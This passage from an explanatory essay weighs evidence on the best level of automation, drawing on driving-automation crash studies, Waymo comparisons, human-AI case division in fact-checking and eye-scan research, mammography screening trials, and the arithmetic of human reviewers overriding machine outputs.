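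The hardest requirement is variation in the level of automation that organisations did not choose for themselves. A hospital may automate its easiest scans first, in which case the automated scans will look safe whatever the software does. A reckless firm may automate more and also test less. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to levels, but they can't supply realistic failure rates. Srivastava and Sah propose three ways to look for something close to random assignment in the field:

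- Some rules require human review above a certain risk score or transaction value. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike except for the review, so a jump in harm at that point probably comes from the review.
- Some jurisdictions introduce human oversight rules earlier than others. Researchers can compare how harm changes in the early places with how it changes over the same period in the late ones.
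- An outside event, such as the arrival of a cloud service in a country, may push firms to automate. This works only if the event affects harm in no other way, which is doubtful here because a new cloud service may also bring better or worse models.

They want a study of more than 500 incidents across several industries, including at least 75 from systems with low automation. They estimate this would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold or greater difference in harm. Experts would code the level of automation in each case, and would have to agree with one another far more often than they would by chance. Most AI incident records don't include the system's level of automation, so they would need new work before use.

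Srivastava and Sah also suggest checking how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result away. For a threefold difference, their formula gives 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4, so an unrecorded factor such as carelessness would have to make both high automation and harm at least 5.4 times as likely. A twofold difference would be easier to explain away, because the threshold is about 3.4, and the study would be less likely to detect it.

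Nobody has yet collected these data, and the analysis as proposed could not find a best middle level. Its main equation for harm has a single slope for automation, so it can show that harm rises or falls overall, but not that it falls and then rises. Suppose 6% of cases end in harm at low automation, 2% at a middle level and 6% at high automation. Comparing the two ends would show no difference, and a straight line through the three evenly spaced levels would be flat. The study would need a third group of incidents from middle levels, large enough to compare with each end, and an equation that allows for a curve.

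## Can partial automation be the most dangerous level?

Driving comes closest to providing crash records for intermediate levels of automation, because manual, partly automated and driverless cars share public roads. The driver must watch the road constantly at Level 2, must take over on request at Level 3, and has nothing to do at Level 4 within the conditions the system is designed for.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. According to the "uncanny valley" argument, such problems make supervised cars more dangerous than both manual and driverless ones, so the safest level would be either no automation or full automation. This is true only if drivers supervise poorly and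 their inattention causes more crashes than the automation prevents. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, but the second is much harder to show.

### What drivers do while the car steers

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and the rest in simulators. Every study compared manual driving with Level 2 (partial) automation. The table gives standardised differences, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A plus sign means the measure was higher under partial automation.

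| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to +0.08 |
| Looking away from what matters for driving | +0.51 | +0.29 to +0.73 |
| Doing other things, all studies | +0.28 | +0.05 to +0.51 |
| Doing other things, simulators only | +0.76 | +0.48 to +1.03 |
| Doing other things, real roads only | +0.11 | −0.07 to +0.29 |

Drivers clearly look away more. It is less certain that they also pick up their phones more on real roads, because the overall figure depends heavily on three simulator samples and Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the phone-use results. They found similar signs in the workload results, but none in the results for looking away.

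Supervising a partly automated car seems to be a different kind of work from driving it, and not clearly less work. People rated manual driving as harder only in studies where they also had a second task to do. On reaction tests, partial automation was very slightly more demanding than manual driving.

Several of the simulator drives lasted twenty minutes or less, which may be too short for attention to collapse. In one hour-long experiment, people under partial automation responded more slowly after 40 minutes, although their average response time over the whole drive was no different. In another, drivers using partial automation took longer glances away from the road towards the end of the drive, while manual drivers' glances did not grow longer.

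None of these findings measure crash rates. Someone whose car keeps its lane reliably can safely look away somewhat more, because a long glance does harm only when it coincides with a failure. The car's design may also matter. Some systems let the driver nudge the wheel without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free in situations that would worry most people. What owners say they would do may differ from how they drive, though.

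### Crashes in cars with Level 2 systems

To see whether the inattention leads to crashes, Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes per mile for cars with partial automation and cars with only emergency features. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and the data covered 17 American states between 2013 and 2022. On motorways and similar roads, where people mostly use partial automation, she counted the crashes it should prevent, such as running into the car ahead and drifting out of the lane. She adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

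Rogues with partial automation hit the car ahead 26% less often than Rogues with emergency braking alone. They also had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only lane-departure prevention. Both results were of borderline statistical significance. Cicchino found differences at least as large, 43% and 31%, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have the system on, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the difference in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation was associated with 11% fewer lane-departure crashes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

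Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, reported in an early bulletin that Nissan's system was preventing crashes, but its 2021 study did not support this. According to IIHS (2024), claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and partial automation brought no further drop. For BMWs, claims were 13% lower with the emergency features and 25% lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. But Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a more capable emergency brake, so the cruise control may not have caused any of the extra reduction. Adding lane centering, which completes the Level 2 package, again made no measurable difference.

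This is often summarised as "no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer", which is fair. These studies also found no sign of a hump, since cars with Level 2 systems did not crash more. But they could hardly have detected one, because they record only whether a car had the system, and owners often leave it off. Cicchino cites a trial in which Volvo drivers used theirs on 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Suppose BMW owners used theirs on 20%, and those miles were otherwise typical. A system that prevented every lane departure while on would lower the car's overall rate by 20%, and one that raised the risk by 85% while on would increase it by 17%. The confidence interval for the BMWs runs from 32% lower to 17% higher, so it includes both.

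Comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off would solve this problem but create another. In 2021, American drivers did 26% of their miles on interstates but had 10% of their crashes there. A system that had no effect on crashes, but that people used only on interstates, would therefore appear to have 62% fewer crashes per mile than the average car. In a study Cicchino cites, Goodall adjusted Tesla's published figures for this and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, than the company had reported.

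### When the car asks for help

At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road constantly but must take over when the car issues a request. The driver may not respond to the request, or the car may not detect in time that it can't handle the situation, in which case nobody is watching the road.

Suppose a car meets 100 situations that it can't handle over some distance. A Level 2 driver who misses 3% of them has 3 crashes. A Level 3 car that recognises 98 of the situations, with a driver who mishandles 2% of the requests to take over, has about 4, because the 2 unrecognised situations also end in crashes. A perfect driver would still have those 2. Raising the car's recognition to 99.5% would bring the total down to about 2.5. So a Level 3 car can be more or less safe than a Level 2 car with the same driving ability, depending largely on how well it recognises situations it can't handle.

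At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, the system must recognise a problem 300 metres away to give the driver ten seconds' warning. A longer warning gives the driver more time to put down a book and work out what is happening, but it requires more capable sensors and will produce more false requests to take over.

Many experiments, enough for Vasta and Biondi to cite three earlier meta-analyses on transfers of control, have measured how people respond to takeover requests. They can't estimate how often a real car will fail to request a takeover. The experiment on silent steering failures described earlier doesn't fill the gap either, because its drivers, unlike Level 3 drivers, were supposed to keep watching. Vasta and Biondi found only one on-road study comparing Level 3 with manual driving, and IIHS calls cars with Level 3 systems very rare. Placing the peak danger at Level 3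 is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one for a car that often fails to request a takeover in time.

### Driverless taxis against human drivers

There is far more evidence at Level 4, nearly all of it about Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by IIHS researchers. It compares Waymo's driverless crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024 with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

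| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result. If humans had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at the local human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

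Reporting has a much bigger effect. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while American drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That reduced the count for Waymo's driverless cars from 372 crashes to 64. If they had kept all 372, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate instead of 68% below it. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and either two of the three agreed on a case or all three discussed it.

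The comparison between Waymo's taxis and human drivers could not match the roads closely. Waymo's permitted area around San Francisco, for example, is roughly the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding places. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human crashes. This suggests that the taxis spend more time on slow streets, where crashes should be milder but not necessarily rarer.

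Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate, but this figure is harder to interpret because 31 of its 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo had no fatal crashes. At the human rate, one would expect about 1.1 in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of seeing none, so the study provides almost no evidence about deaths. It is also inconclusive about crashes with cyclists. Waymo's rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but that is based on three crashes and could easily be due to chance.

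Waymo's own peer-reviewed comparisons are consistent with this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, summarises two of them by Kusano and colleagues. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, driverless cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. In the later one, which covered 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

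Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles suggest that having newer cars explains only a small part of Waymo's safety advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the latest cars had very roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general.

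All of these human benchmarks include drivers who are drunk, tired or texting. This makes them suitable for predicting what happens if driverless taxis replace typical driving, but not for deciding whether a driverless car is as good as a careful driver.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected more sharply to the early studies. They criticised an insurance comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re for estimating how far insured people drove and for merging data from San Francisco and Phoenix. Merging matters because Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is about half its advantage in Phoenix, as the table above shows.

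Chen and Shladover were more critical of Cruise, another driverless taxi company, which claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its human benchmark was one crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles, while the police-reported rate for the San Francisco area in the table is 2.4. A benchmark that includes small bumps is appropriate for a company that reports them, but Chen and Shladover suspected that this one counted some crashes twice and overstated the number within the city. They made their own comparison using Uber trips from 2020, when the pandemic made traffic unusual. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Uber's drivers, Waymo's crashed less often, and test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often. They considered their samples too small for firm conclusions.

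### One machine or several?

If the figures from San Francisco are roughly right, one company's driverless taxis were safer than human drivers and another's were more dangerous, though both were Level 4. That level would then cover a range of hazard rather than a single point on a curve, because it specifies only who has to act, and machines at the same level can differ in how good they are.

This is why a hazard curve based on the cars now on the road can mislead. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes over some distance. A supervised system would have 100 crashes over that distance if left alone, and its driver fails to prevent 3% of them, leaving 3. A different, much better system runs without a driver and has 0.5. Plotted by level of automation, the crash counts are 2, 3 and 0.5, which form a hump with the supervised car at the top. The table follows each system separately, assuming that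 a supervisor would prevent half of the better system's crashes and cause none.

| Arrangement | First system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives | 2 | 2 |
| Machine drives, person supervises | 3 | 0.25 |
| Machine drives unattended | 100 | 0.5 |

Hazard does not peak at partial automation in either column. With the first system, hazard rises with each level of automation, so driving by hand is safest and removing the supervisor would be a disaster. With the better system, the supervised level is the safest of the three. A regulator who saw only the deployed cars might conclude that supervision is the problem and remove it from the first system.

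Supervising a given machine is more dangerous than leaving it unsupervised only if supervisors cause more crashes than they prevent. Let m be the number of crashes the machine would have alone, c the share a supervisor prevents, and e the number the supervisor causes by stepping in wrongly. The supervised system has m(1 − c) + e crashes, which is more than m only if e is larger than m × c. For the first system, the supervisor would have to cause more than 97 crashes. For the better one, causing 0.3 would be enough, because there are so few left to prevent. A true hump is therefore most plausible with very good machines, where choosing the wrong level of automation would also do the least harm.

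The better machines end up running unattended partly because the rules are designed that way. California requires testing with a safety driver in the car before it permits testing without one, and only then allows commercial service. Machines are also withdrawn after failures. Cruise stopped driverless operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, so a chart of later driverless taxis leaves out the worse of the two fleets that Chen and Shladover compared.

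Waymo has published something close to the curve for a single machine. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and a much smaller driverless distance. Whenever the operator took over, the company simulated what the software in use at the time would have done had the operator not intervened, and how other road users would have responded.

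The cars with operators had 17 contacts of any kind, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The simulations added 29 that the operators had apparently prevented. Without operators, there would have been 46 contacts, or 7.5 per million miles instead of 2.8. Counting the driverless miles as well, three actual contacts and five simulated ones were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

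So removing the supervisor would have made this machine more dangerous, multiplying contacts of all kinds by about 2.7. The true factor could be different, because the company ran the simulations itself, with its own model of how people brake and swerve, and did not simulate whether any of the 17 contacts that happened with an operator present would have gone better without one. The operators were also trained people whose job was to watch, and a commuter supervising a Level 2 car would probably have prevented fewer contacts. Even trained operators could do little about another vehicle running into the back of a Waymo, which accounted for 14 of the 18 contacts that actually happened, including the only one in driverless mode.

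The crash reports that Teoh and colleagues coded give a weaker hint about supervisors. Among crashes serious enough for a police report, the automated car hit the other party in 17 of 105 with nobody at the wheel and in 1 of 41 with a driver aboard. But it also did so in 3 of another 12 crashes with both a driver and a remote operator or assistant. These figures are shares of crashes and don't measure how often such crashes happened per mile.

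Even Waymo's driverless cars have remote staff who can help when a car is stuck or its software can't determine what to do. Federal records don't separate this help from remote driving. When a child runs into the road, the car operates almost unattended, because no remote person could act in time. This is less true when a street is blocked and staff have time to help. The low crash rates reflect the performance of the cars and the staff together.

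### A machine that waits for the driver to err

Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles of supervised automation, in that the person drives and the machine brakes only when a collision is close. This is partial automation in the ordinary sense, since person and machine share the task, but the SAE scale puts it at Level 0 because the help is only momentary. It doesn't create the monitoring problem, because the driver is busy driving and never has to take over from the system. If it fails to brake, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, provided that he hasn't come to rely on it.

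An emergency brake can also be mediocre and still help, because it backs up a person who rarely errs. An equally mediocre backup would be nearly useless for a machine that errs often. In the example, the first system's supervisor has to catch 98 of 100 machine errors just to match manual driving, whereas the brake starts from the person's 2 crashes. If it prevents half of them, 1 remains, and even a brake that prevented a tenth would be worth having as long as it seldom braked unnecessarily.

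The crash evidence for emergency braking is also much stronger than for Level 2. In Cicchino's study, Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking ran into the car ahead 49% less often on motorways than Rogues without them (confidence interval 29% to 64%). American studies covering several manufacturers found reductions of 49% to 50% on all roads. These figures come from crashes in everyday driving, so they already include any harm from drivers who pay less attention because they trust the brake.

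Halving front-to-rear crashes would cut the total by only about 16%, because they made up 31% of the human drivers' crash involvements that Teoh and colleagues counted. The cut would be smaller if many of those cars already had emergency braking, which also works less well at high speed and with motorcycles and trucks. Lane-departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts, has a smaller effect. American studies found 7% to 12% fewer of the relevant crashes, and only about half of drivers leave the feature switched on.

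## Should the machine take some cases and people the rest?

The level of automation can also mean the share of cases a machine decides alone, with people deciding the rest. In the control room with 1,000 alarms, the best share was 90%, because the machine did better on the familiar alarms and the operator did better on the strange ones. Real cases seldom fall into two clear groups, so a hospital or loan office needs a rule for which cases go to the machine.

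### Where the error curves cross

Line up the cases from easiest to hardest and give each a position x between 0 and 1, so that the case at x = 0.3 is harder than 30% of the others. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine gets that case wrong, and h(x) the probability that a person does. If the machine takes every case up to a boundary s and people take the rest, the overall error rate is

E(s) = ∫₀ˢ m(x) dx + ∫ₛ¹ h(x) dx

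Moving the boundary up slightly gives the machine a few more cases, on which its error rate is m(s) and people's is h(s). The slope of total error E is therefore m(s) − h(s). E falls as long as the machine has the lower error rate at the boundary, so the owner should stop where the two rates are equal.

As an invented example, suppose m(x) = 0.01 + 0.19x² and h(x) = 0.05 + 0.05x. The machine is very good on easy cases and poor on hard ones, while people vary less.

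| Boundary s | Machine error there | Human error there | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all human) | 1.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.30 | 2.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.61 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 13.2% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| 1 (all machine) | 20.0% | 10.0% | 7.3% |

The curves cross at about 0.61. Dividing the cases at that point removes roughly a quarter of the errors, although neither the machine nor the people have improved.

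If the machine's error is halved on every case, the curves meet only at x = 1, where both error rates are 10%. People then do no better than the machine on any case, so full automation is best, with a total error of 3.7%, and it remains best if the machine improves further. Partial automation is best only if the curves cross partway through the range of cases.

When the cases that are hard for the machine are easy for people, or the reverse, it is better to sort cases by relative advantage than by difficulty, from those where the machine's advantage is largest to those where the person's is. The slope of E then never decreases as s rises, so the curve is convex for any set of cases, and an interior optimum exists whenever the machine is better at some cases and people are better at others. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for sharing authority over a single case, where an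 intermediate level is best only if people's failures to rescue the machine rise in the right way.

The rule also has to account for any difference in harm between the machine's errors and a person's. If a machine's error does twice as much damage because nobody is there to notice it, the boundary in the example drops to 0.35. If it does slightly more than five times as much, the machine should take no cases, because it gets even the easiest ones wrong 1% of the time.

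### How a system decides which cases to pass on

Nobody knows x for a new case, so the system has to estimate it. Many classifiers produce a score, such as a 97% probability that a scan shows disease. Developers can calibrate the scores on cases with known answers, so that about 97% of the scans with that score show disease. Diagnosing disease in all of those scans would then be wrong about 3% of the time. If people get 8% of cases wrong whatever the score, the machine should apply a confidence threshold, keeping the scans that score below 8% or above 92% and passing the rest to people.

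A single threshold for the machine's confidence ignores how well people do on different cases. The machine should keep a case it is 70% likely to get right if a person is only 60% likely to, but hand over one it is 90% likely to get right if a person is 97% likely to. Learned deferral deals with this by training a model on past human decisions to predict where people go wrong. In a fuller version, developers train the classifier and the deferral rule together, adding "leave it to the person" as a possible answer that counts as correct when the person would have been right. The classifier can then specialise in the cases that people find hard. However, developers need records of human decisions on the training cases, and those records go out of date when the staff change.

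Both methods work only if the machine's score predicts its errors. In the invented example, if the score were unrelated to the errors, the 61% of cases the machine kept would be representative of all cases, and total error would be about 7.4%, no better than leaving everything to the machine.

The people must also do as well on the hard cases alone as they did when easy ones were mixed in. If their error rate on the hard cases rose by half, the same division would give a total error of 7.3%, the same as the machine alone. Raising the boundary to 0.81 would recover only part of the gain, bringing the total error to 6.9%. People might get worse because a long run of hard cases is tiring, or because they lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. They might also get better, because the machine would take 61% of the cases, leaving the same staff about two and a half times as long for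 each remaining one.

### Eye photographs, divided on paper

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration. It used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The task was to decide whether a patient needed to see a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which was used as the correct answer.

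Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of cases between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, although a comparison of averages would favour full automation. To divide the cases, Raghu and colleagues trained two extra networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the algorithm's, and ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions. A simpler ranking, by how close the algorithm's score was to 50%, also beat using only doctors or only the algorithm, though by less.

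Part of the gain came from redistributing the doctors' work. An individual doctor was more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs, but each photograph the algorithm graded freed a doctor to give a second or third opinion on another. The mixed arrangement made fewer errors than full automation, but because Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' grades fixed, it used as much of the doctors' time as having no algorithm.

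They also found that the algorithm made no errors on the 44% of photographs ranked safest for it. An owner who counted a machine's error as fifty times worse than a doctor's could still automate those. But the test set was small, so the algorithm might still make errors on such photographs in a clinic.

All of these results, including the figure for full automation, come from a simulation using recorded grades. The doctors had graded photographs of every kind, so the study couldn't show how well they would do if they saw only the hard ones.

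### A fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a division of cases on people who worked under it. Their participants, American adults recruited online, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, and had no web access. The researchers turned its answers into calibrated probabilities that each statement was true.

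In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. Agarwal and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with the AI's at every probability. When the AI put the chance of truth at 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, while people were right 62% of the time. Below 33% and above 69%, people were less accurate than the AI, so those two points became the thresholds for automation. When people couldn't see the AI's probability, the best range to leave to them was slightly narrower, from about 40% to 67%.

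In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The time in the table is an average over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, no AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything, AI's probability shown | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything, one of three broad AI signals shown | 72.5% | 45 |
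| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest without help | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest with its probability shown | 74.9% | 20 |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they kept had no measurable effect, so nearly all the benefit came from the division.

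Full automation was not one of the five arrangements. Agarwal and colleagues calculated its accuracy from the AI's recorded answers, and they filled in the automated part of the divided arrangements in the same way. Relying on recorded answers matters less here than it would in driving, because the AI's label for a statement doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching, and a wrong label doesn't start a chain of events that somebody has to handle. The experiment did measure people's behaviour, which can't be worked out from the AI's records.

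Agarwal and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether people get worse when they see only the hard cases. People without AI help were right about 64% of the time on statements in the uncertain range when easy statements were mixed in, and people who received only the uncertain ones did about as well. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy under which the AI handles only the statements it rates as probably true. Human accuracy on the rest would be 61.2% if people answered as they had before, but they predict 65.3% because they expect people who know that the likely truths are gone to adjust their guesses. They didn't test this prediction. Participants also judged only eight statements in one sitting, so the experiment can't show how people would do after a year of only hard cases, which is closer to Bainbridge's worry about leftover tasks.

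For the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, web access and ran it on 5,000 of the statements. Its error rate was 13.6%, about half of GPT-4o's 26.7%. If people responded to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, the share of statements that people should keep would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the advantage of dividing the work over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

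This resembles the invented example, in which halving the machine's error made full automation best, except that here people still take a small share of cases. Even that share is doubtful, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. But the human data come from amateurs who spent under a minute on each statement, and it might be best to give professional fact-checkers a larger share.

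### Who reads the easy mammograms?

Breast screening looks like an ideal task to divide between AI and radiologists. Over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, a 2026 paper on using AI as a "rule-out" device to remove the lowest-risk scans from radiologists' workload. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan, which catches more cancers than a single reading. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers and the two readers together caught 73.9%.

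The largest completed randomised trial is Sweden's MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women, half of whom had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, which lowered the average from two readings per scan to 1.1 and accounts for the 44% cut in reading work.

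The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, just enough to rule out the increase of 20% or more that the trial was designed to test for. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

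In raw counts, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports 76 more cancers found by screening with AI than without (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 extra detections may be cancers that the next round would have caught anyway, and some may never have caused harm. Results from later rounds should help to tell these apart.

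MASAI tested moving radiologists' effort towards the riskier scans while also helping them spot tumours, and its results can't show how much each contributed. The machine never decided a case alone, so the trial didn't test full automation or a division of cases between machine and people. Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read every scan.

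Other prospective studies come closer to testing the machine alone. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD involved 55,000 women, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. Its paired design compared different ways of reading the same scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the results compared with reading by two radiologists. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers, and AI alone found 2% fewer, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. The AI read scans from new patients, but people read them too, so nobody's care depended on the machine alone.

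*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a still larger British trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites. AI replaces the second reader while the first remains, so this trial will not settle the question either.

| Study | Who reads the lowest-risk scans | Evidence on the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist, with AI marks | None |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Radiologists and AI, in parallel | AI's own readings of new scans, never used alone |
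| British trial | One radiologist and AI | None planned in the main comparison |
| Danish study of 257,671 scans | Radiologists, before the AI existed in the programme | Simulated from old scans |

### What clearing the normal scans would cost

Records can still give an idea of what would happen if a machine cleared the safest scans by itself. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* ran an AI system on 13,896 old mammograms, including an unusually large number with cancer. At the same specificity as the first radiologist, the AI caught 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist caught 68.6%. The AI's scores also tracked the risk well, with 80% of the cancers getting the top score of 10.

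If the programme had let the machine clear every scan that scored 5 or less, radiologists would have had 58% fewer healthy women's scans to read, but 15 of the 949 cancers that screening found (1.6%) would have been missed. (Those scores also included 74 interval cancers, but the radiologists had missed them too.) Clearing scores 6 to 9 as well would have removed another 32% of the healthy scans but missed 54 more cancers, over six times as many per healthy scan removed. As in the invented example, the machine's errors rise steeply as the cases get harder.

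A much larger German study, PRAIM, gives almost the same figure from routine screening. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 262,055 of 461,818 scans as normal. Radiologists still read the tagged scans, recalled 3,067 of those women for further tests and found 45 cancers. That is about 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study, based on the detection rates given in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

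If the machine had cleared those scans alone, the programme would have missed the 45 cancers at that round. It would also have spared 3,022 healthy women a recall, or 67 for each cancer missed, and saved about 524,000 readings at two per scan. A health service that counts only missed cancers should therefore keep a person on every scan, unless radiologists could use the time saved to find more than 45 cancers elsewhere. A service that also counts false alarms and radiologists' hours might reasonably let the machine clear those scans. The PRAIM records don't show how many cancers radiologists would find in the time saved, because they were still reading every scan.

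A trial could hardly measure the loss directly. Even if all 45 cancers were diagnosed before the next screening, they would add only about 0.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women to a rate like MASAI's 1.76. A trial would need about three million women in each group to detect a rise that small, by a standard sample-size calculation. Chest X-rays may be easier to study because disease is more common among them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review of AI that sorts these X-rays without direct input from a radiologist, puts the share with disease at 1% to 20%.

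## Does a person checking the machine beat the machine alone?

When cases are divided between a machine and people, no one checks the machine's share. Many organisations prefer to have a person review every output and make the final decision. Reviewers can correct the machine's errors, but they also override it when it is right, so this arrangement is less safe than it sounds.

### Good overrides and bad ones

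Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A person reviews every answer and can reverse it. The review increases the number of correct answers only if the person reverses more wrong answers than right ones.

| Wrong answers reversed | Right answers reversed | Good overrides per bad one | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 3 | 94% |
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 1 | 90% |
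| 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.67 | 87% |

The person adds value only if good overrides outnumber bad ones. This is hard because the machine gives nine right answers for every wrong one, which leaves many more chances for a bad override. In the second row, the person reverses 60% of the wrong answers and under 7% of the right ones, yet adds nothing. With a machine that is 99% accurate, the person would have to reverse wrong answers more than 99 times as readily as right ones. The same arithmetic applies to someone approving an AI agent's actions. Simply counting overrides is not enough if some errors do more harm than others. If missing a cancer is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, one override that catches a cancer makes up for twenty that raise false alarms.

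To make good overrides, the person must be able to answer some of the questions the machine gets wrong. Suppose the person alone would get 800 of the 1,000 questions right. If their 200 errors include all 100 of the machine's, they can't correct any of the machine's errors. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the person has the right answer to 80 of the questions the machine got wrong, but the wrong answer to 180 that it got right. If they overrode the machine every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 80%. So the person must also sense which of those 260 disagreements they are right about. If they overrode the machine in 60 of the 80 and only 45 of the 180, accuracy would rise from the machine's 90% to 91.5%.

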